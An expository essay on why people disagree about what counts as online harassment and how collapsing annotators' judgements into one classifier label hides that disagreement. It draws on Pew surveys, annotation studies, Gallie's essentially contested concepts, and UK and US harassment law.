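# Subjectivity in Online Harassment and the Limits of a Single Classifier Label

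## What online harassment is and how a classifier is given a label for it

Online harassment is unwanted or abusive conduct aimed at a person over the internet. It includes insults, threats, sexual messages and the publication of someone's home address. People often judge it by its effect, repetition and setting as well as its words. Social media companies carry more messages than any staff could read, so they rely partly on classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a message is to be abusive. Developers build a classifier from messages that people have already labelled, and each message usually ends up with a single label even though people disagree about which messages are abusive.

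A survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, shows how the disagreement arises. In *Crossing the Line*, Smith and Duggan (2018) asked 993 American adults about a fictional woman called Julie, who defends one side of a political controversy on social media. Some people reply in support and some against. As more people see the post, she receives unkind messages, and then a popular blogger with thousands of followers shares it. Respondents were split on these events, with 43% counting the unkind messages as harassment and 17% counting the blogger's sharing of the post. Julie then receives vulgar messages, has sexual pictures of her doctored and is threatened, and about 85% of respondents called each of these harassment.

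Suppose the blogger's followers now send Julie sixty unkind replies in an evening, one each. Julie sees all sixty, from strangers, and may well experience them as a single attack. Each follower has sent one rude sentence to someone who took a public position, and may not know about the other fifty-nine. A bystander who comes across one of the replies cannot tell whether its author is a stranger, an old friend or a man who also wrote last week. All three can understand the words and still judge the event differently. Smith and Duggan's figures suggest that context affects these judgments a lot. When they gave another 1,096 people a story in which a friend leaks Julie's private conversation and strangers then send her unkind messages, 71% called those messages harassment. The two stories differ in more than the leak, so it may not explain the whole gap, but the description of the messages is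 almost the same in both.

### Harassment and its neighbours

Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman (2017), in *The View from the Other Side*, found no standard definition of online harassment, and Razi, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Harassment on TikTok*, found that the field still has no unified one. According to Rahaman and Sen (2026), in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication*, most definitions share two parts: the behaviour is unwanted and happens through electronic communication, and it violates a person's dignity by making their surroundings hostile or degrading. Definitions differ on whether the behaviour must recur, whether the sender must mean harm, and whether the two people must know each other.

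Razi and colleagues include intent in their definition of harassment. Rahaman and Sen consider intent almost impossible to confirm on social media, and observe that researchers therefore define harassment by how the targeted person or a third party understands the behaviour. This avoids the need to confirm intent, but it means two people can apply the same definition correctly to the same message and reach different answers.

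Defining harassment through words alone avoids this. *Analyzing and learning the language for different types of harassment* (2018) treats harassing language as offensive language that contains profanity or strongly rude, vulgar or threatening wording, and uses "cyberbullying" as a synonym for harassment. Annotators (the people who label messages for a dataset) can apply this definition to a single message. But it leaves out polite messages that a stranger sends every night after being told to stop.

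*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates four concepts that computer scientists often conflate. Online harassment, in the last row below, overlaps with all of them.

| Concept | Usual meaning | Aimed at | Can one message be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or abusive text that may drive people out of a conversation | Often nobody in particular | Usually treated as if so |
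| Offensive language | Insults, profanity or vulgar remarks that may hurt feelings | Often nobody in particular | Usually treated as if so |
| Hate speech | An attack on people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality | A group, or someone as a member of it | Usually treated as if so |
| Cyberbullying | Repeated, deliberate aggression towards someone in a weaker position | A particular person | No |
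| Online harassment | Unwanted or abusive conduct | A particular person | Sometimes |

Harassment is different from toxic language. "I know which bus your daughter takes" contains no rude word but may be serious harassment, while a football fan's post swearing at the television is toxic but harasses nobody. Researchers have used these terms loosely. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 219 computer science papers and found that 16% referred to no definition and 58% contained ambiguity. Nineteen papers that mentioned cyberbullying studied aggression without the repetition that makes it bullying.

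### What the words leave out

Whether a message is harassment can depend on facts outside the message. The clearest example is repetition, since the tenth message may read exactly like the first. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, protects everyone from repeated unwanted contact, but a moderator who sees only one message can't confirm that it is repeated or that it is unwanted. The relationship between the people involved can also matter. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) policy forbids "malicious, unreciprocated targeting" but exempts friends who use abusive-sounding terms with each other by consent. X sometimes needs to hear from the targeted person to tell these cases apart before it acts.

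Power is harder to observe. Huang and colleagues list an imbalance of power, along with repetition, as a mark of cyberbullying, but a sentence seldom shows who has more power. Meta uses public status as a rough substitute, allowing harsher comments about public figures, including people with over a million followers, than about private individuals. A single message also doesn't show how many people are sending them. Meta has separate rules against "directed mass harassment", which treat the involvement of many people as part of the offence. In social virtual reality, there may be no words to examine, since *Safe Guard* (2024) describes harassment there by movement and gesture.

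According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company's published estimate of how common bullying and harassment are on its services counts only cases that need no deeper understanding of context or meaning. The estimate therefore omits many of the cases people would be most likely to disagree about.

### From message to label to score

We can follow one of the replies to Julie, "People like you should stay off the internet", through the standard procedure for building a classifier.

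A message first has to enter the dataset. A random sample would be mostly harmless, so developers look where they expect abuse. Rahaman and Sen collected 8,000 tweets containing keywords they associated with harassment, of which 5,231 were usable. The reply to Julie has no obvious keyword and would probably have been left out. Balayn and colleagues criticise keyword sampling because the classifier learns that abuse consists of certain words and is never trained on subtle or coded attacks. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) instead gathered 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and scored them with Perspective API, an existing toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They then sampled more heavily from the upper middle of the scale, where annotators in a pilot had agreed least. Their final set of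 107,620 comments is well suited to studying disagreement, though it probably overstates how common disagreement is in ordinary traffic.

Next, annotators read the reply, often without Julie's post or the rest of the thread. Kumar and colleagues dropped "off-topic" from their categories because their annotators had no context to judge it by. The instructions define what annotators must decide, and changing a single word can change that. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About 60% mentioned insults or demeaning remarks for "toxic", compared with about 43% for "offensive". "Toxic" also drew the widest range of answers, including threats and unconstructive comments, so the researchers adopted that word. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) quotes a narrower meaning from Perspective API: rude, disrespectful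 or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Neither meaning requires the comment to target a person.

Several annotators judge each message, because any one of them may be careless or unusual. Kumar and colleagues settled on five after a test in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. With two ratings, 37% of comments came close to their ten-person average, and with five, 78% did. The developer then reduces the ratings to one answer. Kumar and colleagues took the median, the middle rating of the five. Rahaman and Sen had three students sort each tweet into a category and kept the most common answer, a method called majority vote. Suppose two of five annotators call the reply to Julie harassment. Under majority vote, it enters the dataset as "not harassment", the same label it would get if all five thought it harmless. This becomes its ground-truth label, which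 developers use to train and score the classifier.

In training, the developer adjusts the classifier until its output on the labelled messages matches their labels as closely as possible. For a new message, the classifier returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The company chooses a threshold, treats anything above it as harassment and decides what to do next. X's options, for instance, range from ranking a post lower among the replies to suspending the account. Large language models now do some of this detection, but whoever deploys one still needs labelled messages to test how well it works.

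### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same answers. Raw agreement flatters them when most messages are harmless. If two annotators each call 90% of messages harmless, they will agree on 82% by luck alone. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

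If the two actually agree on 90% of messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Annotators may reach a high kappa, a measure of agreement, because they share a rule or because the question is easy. Two of the researchers on *Harassment on TikTok* wrote a codebook together, applied it separately to 190 videos and reached an average kappa of 0.82. When Kumar and colleagues had groups of five annotators assign categories such as insult or threat to comments, the median group reached 0.10 and the best 0.57. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the two researchers had agreed on categories through discussion beforehand, while Kumar's annotators had only written instructions.

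Accuracy measures compare the classifier's output with the ground-truth labels. Suppose a classifier scores eight replies to Julie, four of which are labelled harassment by majority vote. It gives those four scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and the other four 0.75, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags four replies. The reply scored 0.75 is a false positive, because it is flagged but not labelled harassment. The reply scored 0.40 is a false negative, because it is labelled harassment but not flagged. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are labelled harassment, here three of four. Recall is the share of harassment-labelled messages that the classifier flags, also three of four. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would increase precision to 100% but reduce recall to 50%.

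ROC AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen message labelled harassment scores higher than a randomly chosen message labelled harmless, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the classifier ranks fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs correctly, which gives 0.875.

Suppose the reply that scored 0.75 is "People like you should stay off the internet", and one more of its five annotators decides that it is harassment. Its label changes to harassment. At the 0.6 threshold, precision rises to 100% and recall to 80%, and ROC AUC rises to 1, even though the classifier has not changed.

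Whether that change corrects a mistake depends on whether, as the procedure assumes, each message has one correct answer that annotators report with some error. If it does, disagreement is noise that pooling reduces. For example, five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. This is a sensible way to treat errors from fatigue and misreading. But the two annotators who first objected to the reply may have read it carefully. They may have received such replies themselves, or taken "people like you" to refer to Julie's sex, and the label does not record their reasons. If harassment is an essentially contested concept, meaning that informed people continue to disagree about its proper use, then the assumption fails even for careful annotators.

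### Three questions inside one label

An annotator who has no doubts about the reply may still be unsure which question to answer: whether a person in Julie's place would feel harassed, whether the message breaks a rule, or whether the platform should do anything about it. Answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

Smith and Duggan asked separately whether messages were harassment and whether the social media service should have stepped in. For the unkind messages, 43% of respondents saw harassment, but only 20% thought the service should have stepped in at that point. For the vulgar messages, the shares were 85% and 66%. Kumar and colleagues found a similar reluctance with toxicity. In their study, 30% of annotators would not have removed any comment from a platform, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Rahaman and Sen asked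 about 360 annotators how much harassment each tweet contained and whether they wanted it filtered. Annotators were more likely to want a tweet filtered when they perceived more intense harassment, but at the same intensity, their answers also varied with the kind of harassment, so the intensity rating alone was not enough to infer whether they wanted a tweet filtered.

Whether a message breaks a platform's rules is a separate question. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), writing about hate speech, describes platform policies as enforcement tools whose thresholds and exceptions often differ from both the law and dataset labels. X warns that it will not act on every insulting term that somebody finds offensive. Under its *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy*, a post that would otherwise break the rules may occasionally stay up in the public interest.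 A rule can also depend on how the target feels. Meta protects private adults from targeted cursing only if they report it themselves, partly because a report helps the company understand that the person feels bullied, and an annotator cannot make that report for Julie.

An annotator who marks "People like you should stay off the internet" as "not harassment" may think that Julie has no reason to mind the comment, that no rule forbids it, or that no company should delete it. The dataset records the same label for all three opinions.

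## Arguments over whether harassment has one correct label

A three-to-two split among five annotators over the reply "People like you should stay off the internet" does not prove that the reply has no correct label. Witnesses can disagree about how many people attended a march even though a definite number did. Anyone who thinks two opposite labels can be equally good needs a further argument about what kind of concept harassment is, usually that it is essentially contested.

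### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), used the title phrase for concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. He thought people could disagree about democracy forever while giving each other good reasons, without being confused or only voicing their tastes.

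Gallie explained this with an invented sport a little like skittles. One team relies on fast bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. The sport has no points or referees, and the champions are whichever team plays best. At any moment, one team has the largest and loudest crowd, and everyone can agree that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the champions because they think it plays better. A majority vote among annotators settles something like effective championship. Nobody disputes that three out of five annotators called the reply harmless, but on Gallie's picture the count gives the other two no reason to change their minds.

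Gallie set seven conditions. The concept must be appraisive, which for him means that applying it credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity. It must be open, meaning that new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as achieving it. Each side must know that others contest its usage and have some grasp of their criteria. These five conditions define the concept, but Gallie saw that they would also fit a confusion in which two groups use one word for two different things. He therefore added that all sides must trace their usage to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

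The concept of harassment has several parts that people can rank differently. One person looks mainly at what the sixty replies did to Julie, and another at what each follower meant by sending one. The concept is also open to new cases, since someone who defined harassment with telephone calls in mind would not have anticipated sixty strangers sending one message each.

Gallie's requirement that a contested concept name a valued achievement is the hardest for harassment to meet, because calling something harassment condemns it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis, Pennanen (2021) reports that several philosophers would extend the idea to things people disapprove of, and that some have proposed rape and violence as examples. Pennanen sees a difficulty with this, because an achievement is something people try to bring about, and it is hard to imagine Gallie's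 teams competing to play worst. One possible repair is to say that people are arguing about how to treat an opponent decently in public, and that "harassment" is their word for failing to do so. Someone who prizes blunt argument and someone who prizes freedom from intimidation could then be rivals in Gallie's sense.

No single exemplar of decent treatment comes to mind, but Gallie didn't require one for democracy, accepting instead a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms. Threats and doctored sexual pictures, which most of Smith and Duggan's respondents called harassment, might serve as clear examples of mistreatment. Some evidence also suggests that arguing about harassment has improved people's understanding of it. In the mid-1970s some American courts treated a supervisor's sexual advances as a private matter. Feminist lawyers argued that such advances were sex discrimination,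 and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed.

Harassment fits Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept only loosely, and only when people are arguing about it. An annotator who clicks "not harassment" after four seconds may have no rival criterion in mind. Pennanen concludes that philosophers have arguably not made a firm case that essentially contested concepts are a special kind of concept, and locates the contest in how people use a concept to persuade one another. If that is right, "harassment" can be contested in a debate over platform policy even if most of the disagreement in a dataset has more ordinary causes.

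### Contested or merely vague

The term "essentially contested" is easy to overuse. In writing about the disputed American presidential election of 2000, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron searched law journals and listed 43 concepts that authors had called essentially contested, including bankruptcy and motherhood. Many of these authors meant only that the debate was fierce and showed no sign of ending.

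Vagueness is a different problem. Bowker (2026) writes in *When I say essentially contested concept* that "precision cures vagueness". If a platform decides that four unwanted messages in a day count as "repeated" and three do not, the rule is arbitrary, but few people will feel that it misrepresents what harassment means. A rule that ignores the sender's intention is just as precise, but people who think intention matters will reject it. Waldron makes a similar distinction between retail disagreement, over what a particular provision requires, and wholesale disagreement, over what the ideal itself is. Annotators disagree in both ways. Experiments with prescriptive annotation, in which annotators are asked to apply a written rule, have found that instructions can reduce retail disagreement.

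Some labels can be mistaken even when people disagree wholesale about what counts as harassment. Gallie accepts that no general principle can settle which use of a contested concept is best, but he argues that evidence can still have force for people on all sides. For example, a bystander who cares mostly about intention might think the followers' replies to Julie are ordinary rudeness. Learning that the blogger had told followers to "make her regret it" would give the bystander a good reason to call the episode harassment, and someone who had stressed free argument should at least find that instruction awkward for their view. A guess by an annotator who never opened the thread does not deserve the same weight as these informed judgments.

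### From concept to instrument

Political scientists met this problem long before developers did, because they wanted to score countries on how democratic they were. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels of this work. A researcher starts with a background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word, then chooses one explicit meaning, finds indicators of it, and uses them to score cases. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this kind of reasoning to machine learning. In the terms of *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the researcher turns a concept into a construct, an explicit definition of what to measure, and then builds an instrument to measure it.

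For the reply to Julie, the concept is harassment. A construct might be "an unwanted message that a reasonable person in Julie's place would find degrading". The instrument is the whole labelling procedure, from the question annotators see to how the developer combines their answers.

Choosing a definition of harassment is separate from applying it correctly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) describes two ways to define hate speech, as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. "Immigrants should never be allowed to vote" calls for no violence but arguably denies people's standing, so two annotators could label it differently even if each applied a definition correctly. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) points out that the same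 label can therefore mean different things in different datasets. This may partly explain why classifiers perform poorly on datasets other than their own. Balayn and colleagues cite a model whose F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70 on its own test data and 21.1 on another dataset.

Many developers never write down what they mean by harassment. If annotators are asked only "Is this harassment?", each has to use their own definition. Suppose three of five annotators require a threat or an insult, and two require only that Julie would feel driven away. The majority vote then follows the definition that is more common in that group, and may follow the other one for the next message. The labels therefore depend on definitions that the developers neither chose nor documented. Even a published definition may not match the one annotators used, as Hartmann and colleagues found for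 Perspective API.

The accuracy score does not reveal the problem, because it compares the classifier with the same labels. *Position* (2025), a later version of the measurement argument, notes that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check against, and that labels are not valid just because they are widely used. It treats contestedness as one aspect of content validity, meaning how well an instrument covers the concept it is supposed to measure. Some researchers have begun to write out their definitions at length. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) publishes full "concept specs" for terms such as hate speech, slurs included, so that others can inspect them. Publishing a definition lets critics object to it, but doesn't prove that it is a good one.

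### A harassment scale that failed on single tweets

In *Modifying Existing Aggression and Verbal Violence Scales for Measuring Harassment*, Guberman and Hemphill tried to measure "verbal violence" in individual tweets and train harassment classifiers on the results. They developed their method with unusual care but reported that it had not worked. They started with the Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire, an established psychological test in which people describe their own tendencies, and rewrote its items so that a stranger could apply them to a tweet. For example, "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me" became an item about whether the user shares opinions of people or groups the user disagrees with. They dropped most items about physical aggression, such as an urge to strike somebody, because readers could not judge them. They then added items from cyberbullying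 research and one of their own on personal attacks, which brought the final scale to fourteen items.

The tweets came from GamerGate, a controversy among video game players that many people regard as a campaign to harass women. Before starting, annotators had to match the researchers' ratings on at least twelve of the fourteen items. In a practice round, two annotators rated each of 20 tweets and agreed 70% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 94% on threats of violence to 44% on whether the user felt unfairly treated.

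The 94% agreement is probably largely due to chance, because threats were so rare. Six annotators later rated 900 tweets, one annotator per tweet, and found threats of physical violence in only two. For each of those two tweets, the annotator answered yes to both violence items, even though one item covered threats made to defend the user's rights and the other covered threats made for any other reason.

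Annotators complained of too little context 42 times and of dead links or missing content 107 times. Some items required inside knowledge. For example, a tweet claiming that GamerGate's supporters loved inclusivity and diversity could have been a sincere defence or a joke at their expense. Annotators also disagreed over whether posting a link to an inflammatory article meant endorsing it. Women gave slightly higher aggression scores, but each tweet had only one annotator, so the women may have rated harsher tweets.

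The scale could also rate a targeted person as far more aggressive than someone stalking her family, even if annotators agreed on every item. Suppose Julie answers her critics, "You are twisting what I said, and it's unfair." An annotator could reasonably mark that she openly disagrees, retaliates, feels unfairly treated, feels misrepresented and defends herself, for five points out of fourteen. "I know which bus your daughter takes" might score one or two, close to the average tweet's 1.7. Guberman and Hemphill warn that a measure can be highly reliable but invalid, and conclude that violent traits in people do not map readily onto traits in content.

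Their failure is only weak evidence that harassment has no correct label, because so many of the annotators' difficulties came from missing facts, and someone with the whole thread might have resolved them. The failure is better evidence against labelling tweets one at a time. Guberman and Hemphill suggest that annotators should label each tweet with the conversation in view and then label the conversation as a whole. They also suggest using the number of accounts involved and the speed of their messages, since GamerGate often involved many people attacking one person.

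### How the law combines two points of view

Courts must decide yes or no whether conduct was harassment, even though the concept is disputed. Several legal tests for deciding this combine the targeted person's experience with an external standard.

Section 26 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 covers harassment in settings such as work, education and services. It defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. To decide whether conduct had that effect, a tribunal must consider the person's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018), the Court of Appeal explained that a claim based on effect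 fails if the person did not perceive the conduct that way or if it was not reasonable to regard it that way. If the sender's purpose was to violate the person's dignity, the tribunal does not need to establish the effect.

In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers online harassment by strangers. It prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. A person ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment. When one person is targeted, a course of conduct requires at least two occasions, so a follower who sends Julie one rude reply has not pursued one on their own. The blogger could be in a worse position, because the Act also attributes conduct to anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures it.

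In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), Teresa Harris, a manager, sued her employer in the United States because the company's president repeatedly insulted her as a woman and made sexual remarks. A lower court rejected her claim, partly because the conduct had not seriously harmed her psychological well-being. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, ruling that Harris had to show that she perceived her workplace as abusive and that a reasonable person would too, but not that she had suffered psychological injury. It told judges to consider all the circumstances, including how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was and whether it interfered with her work.

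A dataset that followed any of these tests would need much more than a yes or no for each message.

| Test | From the targeted person | From an outside standard | About the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010, section 26 | Whether the conduct was unwanted, and how the person perceived its effect | Whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect | Link to a protected characteristic, the sender's purpose, other circumstances |
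| Protection from Harassment Act 1997 | Evidence of alarm, distress or similar effects | What a reasonable person with the sender's information would think | Separate occasions, who sent or encouraged the messages, any defence |
| *Harris v. Forklift Systems* | Whether the person found the environment abusive | Whether a reasonable person would find it abusive | Link to sex, frequency, severity, threats or humiliation, interference with work |

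Ordinary annotators can supply, at most, the third column. Five annotators judging what a reasonable person would think are a little like a small jury, but a jury hears evidence about the relationship and the earlier messages. Annotators also cannot report how Julie felt. Their label applies to a single message, while all three tests concern how someone behaved towards someone else, and one message is only part of the evidence for that.

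The reasonableness standard also leaves room for disagreement. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the ruling in *Harris*, complained that "abusive" was unclear and that adding a reasonable person did little to clarify it, so juries would decide with almost no guidance. Two years earlier, in *Ellison v. Brady*, a federal appeals court had asked what a reasonable woman would think, because it believed a supposedly neutral standard tended to reflect men's experience. The law gets one verdict by giving a judge or jury authority to decide after hearing both sides, with a right of appeal. That procedure can make a verdict legitimate even if another jury would have decided differently. A majority vote among five annotators also produces one answer, but without a hearing or a right of appeal.

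### Offence and prejudice

The most serious argument against treating these judgements as subjective concerns hate speech. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that researchers have seen annotators disagree about racism and sexism and wrongly inferred that both are matters of individual opinion. According to the paper, offence is individual because only the offended person knows how offended they are, but prejudice relies on stereotypes that a society shares and researchers can catalogue. A statement draws on such a stereotype whether or not a particular reader minds, so the correct label depends on the culture and the time but not on the individual annotator.

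Whether something offends a reader is a separate question from whether it is hateful or stereotypes a group. Many readers will find the sentence "Women need to be protected" kind and can truthfully report that it does not offend them, but an annotator looking for a stereotype should find one, because the sentence presents women as weak. Similarly, a burning flag may offend an American and leave a European unmoved, but the strength of the American's feeling does not make the act hateful.

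Cercas Curry and colleagues can also explain why annotators disagree about questions that have a correct answer. Some annotators report how offended they feel when the developer wanted to know about prejudice. Others lack the experience needed to recognise a stereotype, and some won't call a statement "racist" if they agree with it. The researchers therefore propose that developers collect offence and prejudice as separate labels, ask directly whether a statement refers to a stereotype, recruit people with relevant expertise or experience, and let annotators say when they lack it.

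The argument works well for part of the dispute over "People like you should stay off the internet". If the sender meant women, the reply draws on the old idea that women do not belong in public debate, and it is sexist even if Julie laughs at it. If the sender meant people who share Julie's politics, it may be nasty without being sexist. Annotators who disagree about this are guessing at a fact about what the sender meant.

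Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument for separating individual reactions from hate speech does not carry over to harassment as a whole. "I know which bus your daughter takes" contains no stereotype, and neither does a polite message that arrives every night after the recipient has asked the sender to stop. The nightly message is harassment partly because the recipient does not want it, and only the recipient can settle whether it is wanted. Some individual reactions therefore belong in the definition of harassment.

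Even for hate speech, there may be a correct label that developers have no practical way to obtain. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to the targeted group does not guarantee that an annotator is competent, that developers probably cannot recruit people able to recognise every instance, and that they may not know which characteristics to look for. They also describe the borders of prejudice as fuzzy and in need of continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. A developer who can identify competent annotators only by checking their answers must already know the correct answer. These difficulties do not justify using majority vote instead. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that when only a minority of annotators have the experience needed to recognise misogyny, the minority's disagreement matters.

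Perspectivists, who keep and model differing judgements without reducing them to one truth, can use these concessions to argue that if nobody can say in advance which annotators will see what the others miss, a developer should keep all their answers. They can argue this without believing that all the answers are equally good. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile (2023) distinguish weaker versions of the approach, which gather several views but still reduce them to one label, from a stronger version that carries the separate labels through to the finished model.

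Keeping every annotator's answer leaves harder problems unsolved, however. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) accepts that disagreement can be informative, but argues that perspectivist work makes its own assumptions and faces practical and normative problems. Zeerak Talat worked on both this paper and *Subjective Isms?*, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Stored labels still don't include the annotators' reasons, and one woman among five annotators cannot represent women in general. A platform that has stored all five answers still has to decide whether to remove the reply.

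One annotator might call a reply harmless because he thinks women should expect such treatment online, while another calls it harassment because she has received dozens like it and knows what usually follows. Annotator-level labels accurately record this disagreement. A soft label records only the share of annotators who gave each answer, so it counts his judgement and hers equally. That equal weighting needs a justification beyond the fact that they disagree.

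## Surveys and interviews: where people draw the line

Surveys can show how often ordinary people disagree about harassment and whether the disagreement follows a pattern. Interviews can reveal some of the reasons, which stored labels don't record. In most of the studies below, the questions named harassment. In a few, the questions were about hate speech or harmful content in general, so those findings apply less directly to harassment.

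### One story, seven steps

Smith and Duggan surveyed 4,151 American adults in March 2017 and gave some of them a story in which a man called David offends a friend in a private conversation about politics, and the friend passes the conversation on. Of those who read it, 89% said that David experienced online harassment at some point, 4% said he did not and 7% were unsure. They also marked which steps in the story they considered harassment. The last column below applies their answers to labelling by giving the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen respondents would call the step harassment.

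| What happens | Respondents who call it harassment | Chance that a majority of five would |
|---|---|---|
| David offends his friend | 5% | Under 1% |
| The friend forwards the conversation | 48% | 46% |
| Someone posts it publicly | 54% | 57% |
| Strangers send unkind messages | 72% | 86% |
| The messages become vulgar | 82% | 96% |
| Someone posts David's phone number and address | 85% | 97% |
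| David receives threats | 85% | 97% |

Two separate panels of five would disagree almost half the time about the public posting, but only one time in twenty about the threats. Nearly everyone agrees that the episode contains harassment, yet a developer who labelled it step by step would get nearly random labels for two of the seven steps.

The share of respondents who saw harassment does not rise steadily through Julie's story. Far fewer saw it in the blogger's sharing of her post than in the unkind messages before it, even though the vulgar messages came afterwards. Respondents seem to have judged each act separately instead of asking how bad Julie's situation had become. The survey encouraged this by asking about individual elements, as most labelling tasks do.

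Women and men also drew the line in different places. Half of the women counted Julie's unkind messages as harassment, compared with 35% of the men. Fewer counted the blogger's share as harassment, 24% of women and 9% of men. The gap was smaller for the vulgar messages, the doctored pictures and the threats, which roughly nine in ten women and eight in ten men called harassment. If a developer recruited five men at random from this survey, there would be about a 24% chance that a majority of them would call the unkind messages harassment, compared with 50% for five women.

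The sex of the person in the story mattered much less. Smith and Duggan gave another group David's story with a woman in his place, and 91% said she experienced harassment, compared with 89% for David. The answers for individual steps were nearly identical too. Roughly a thousand people read each version, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points. The character's sex might also have mattered more if the story had included sexist abuse.

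Another group read about John, whose story matches Julie's except that the insults and doctored pictures are racial rather than sexual. Similar shares called the vulgar messages harassment (82% for John, 85% for Julie), but fewer people wanted the social media service to step in in John's case.

| Step | John: harassment | John: service should act | Julie: harassment | Julie: service should act |
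|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar messages | 82% | 57% | 85% | 66% |
| Doctored pictures | 80% | 57% | 84% | 71% |
| Threats | 82% | 67% | 85% | 76% |

The share of people who called the unkind messages Julie received harassment was 23 points higher than the share who wanted action. For the threats against her, the gap was only nine points. A company therefore can't work out how many people want a message removed by subtracting a fixed amount from the share who call it harassment.

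Everyone who read a given story had the same facts, so differences in the facts cannot explain why they disagreed. Some of the disagreement may instead come from what respondents imagined, because the story mentions "unkind messages" without quoting any. One respondent may have imagined a sneer about Julie's politics, and another a remark about her children. Respondents also knew that threats would follow, which Julie would not have known when the first unkind message arrived, and none of them had anything at stake.

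### What people call their own experience

People asked about real incidents don't have to imagine the stakes. *The State of Online Harassment* (Pew Research Center, 2021) reports a survey of 10,093 American adults in September 2020. Pew gave respondents a list of six behaviours: offensive name-calling, purposeful embarrassment, physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment. It counted the 41% of adults who had experienced at least one of these online as having experienced online harassment.

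Pew Research Center then asked this 41% whether they considered their most recent incident to be "online harassment", and 43% said yes, 36% said no and 21% were unsure. Counting only the people who said yes would reduce the figure from 41% of adults to about 18%. This probably underestimates how many people have ever been harassed by their own standard, because some of the others may have had an earlier and worse experience.

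Whether people called their latest incident harassment depended a lot on what had happened. About a third of those who had faced only name-calling or embarrassment did so, compared with at least six in ten for each of the more serious behaviours. People who had faced several kinds of behaviour were also more likely to use the label than those who had faced one (60% against 35%). Still, 38% of people whose latest incident included sexual harassment, and 39% of those whose incident included sustained harassment, either rejected the label "online harassment" or were unsure about it. This is odd, since both items on Pew's list already contain the word "harassment". Perhaps some of these people thought of the incident as harassment that merely happened to be online, but Pew did not ask.

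Women were more likely than men to call their latest incident harassment (50% against 36%). The gap is almost the same size as the one over Julie's unkind messages, but it is harder to interpret because the women and men were describing different events. Women had more often experienced sexual harassment online (16% against 5%) and stalking (13% against 9%), while men had more often experienced name-calling (35% against 26%) and physical threats (16% against 11%). These differences in experience may explain some of the gap. They can't explain the gap over Julie's unkind messages, because women and men read the same story. Together, the two surveys therefore make a better case for a difference in standards than either does alone. Black (54%) and Hispanic (47%) respondents were also more likely than White respondents (40%) to call their latest incident harassment. Smith and Duggan published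 no matching comparison by race, so either different experiences or different standards could explain these gaps.

Pew found that 40% of people who called their experience harassment were very or extremely upset by it, compared with 9% of those who rejected the label. But a third of those who used the label were upset only a little or not at all, so asking people how upset they were is a poor substitute for asking whether they were harassed. People who used the label were also more likely to call online harassment a major problem (69%, compared with 51% of those who rejected it), and the difference persisted when Pew controlled for severity, gender and race or ethnicity. It is unclear whether the attitude shapes the label or the experience shapes the attitude.

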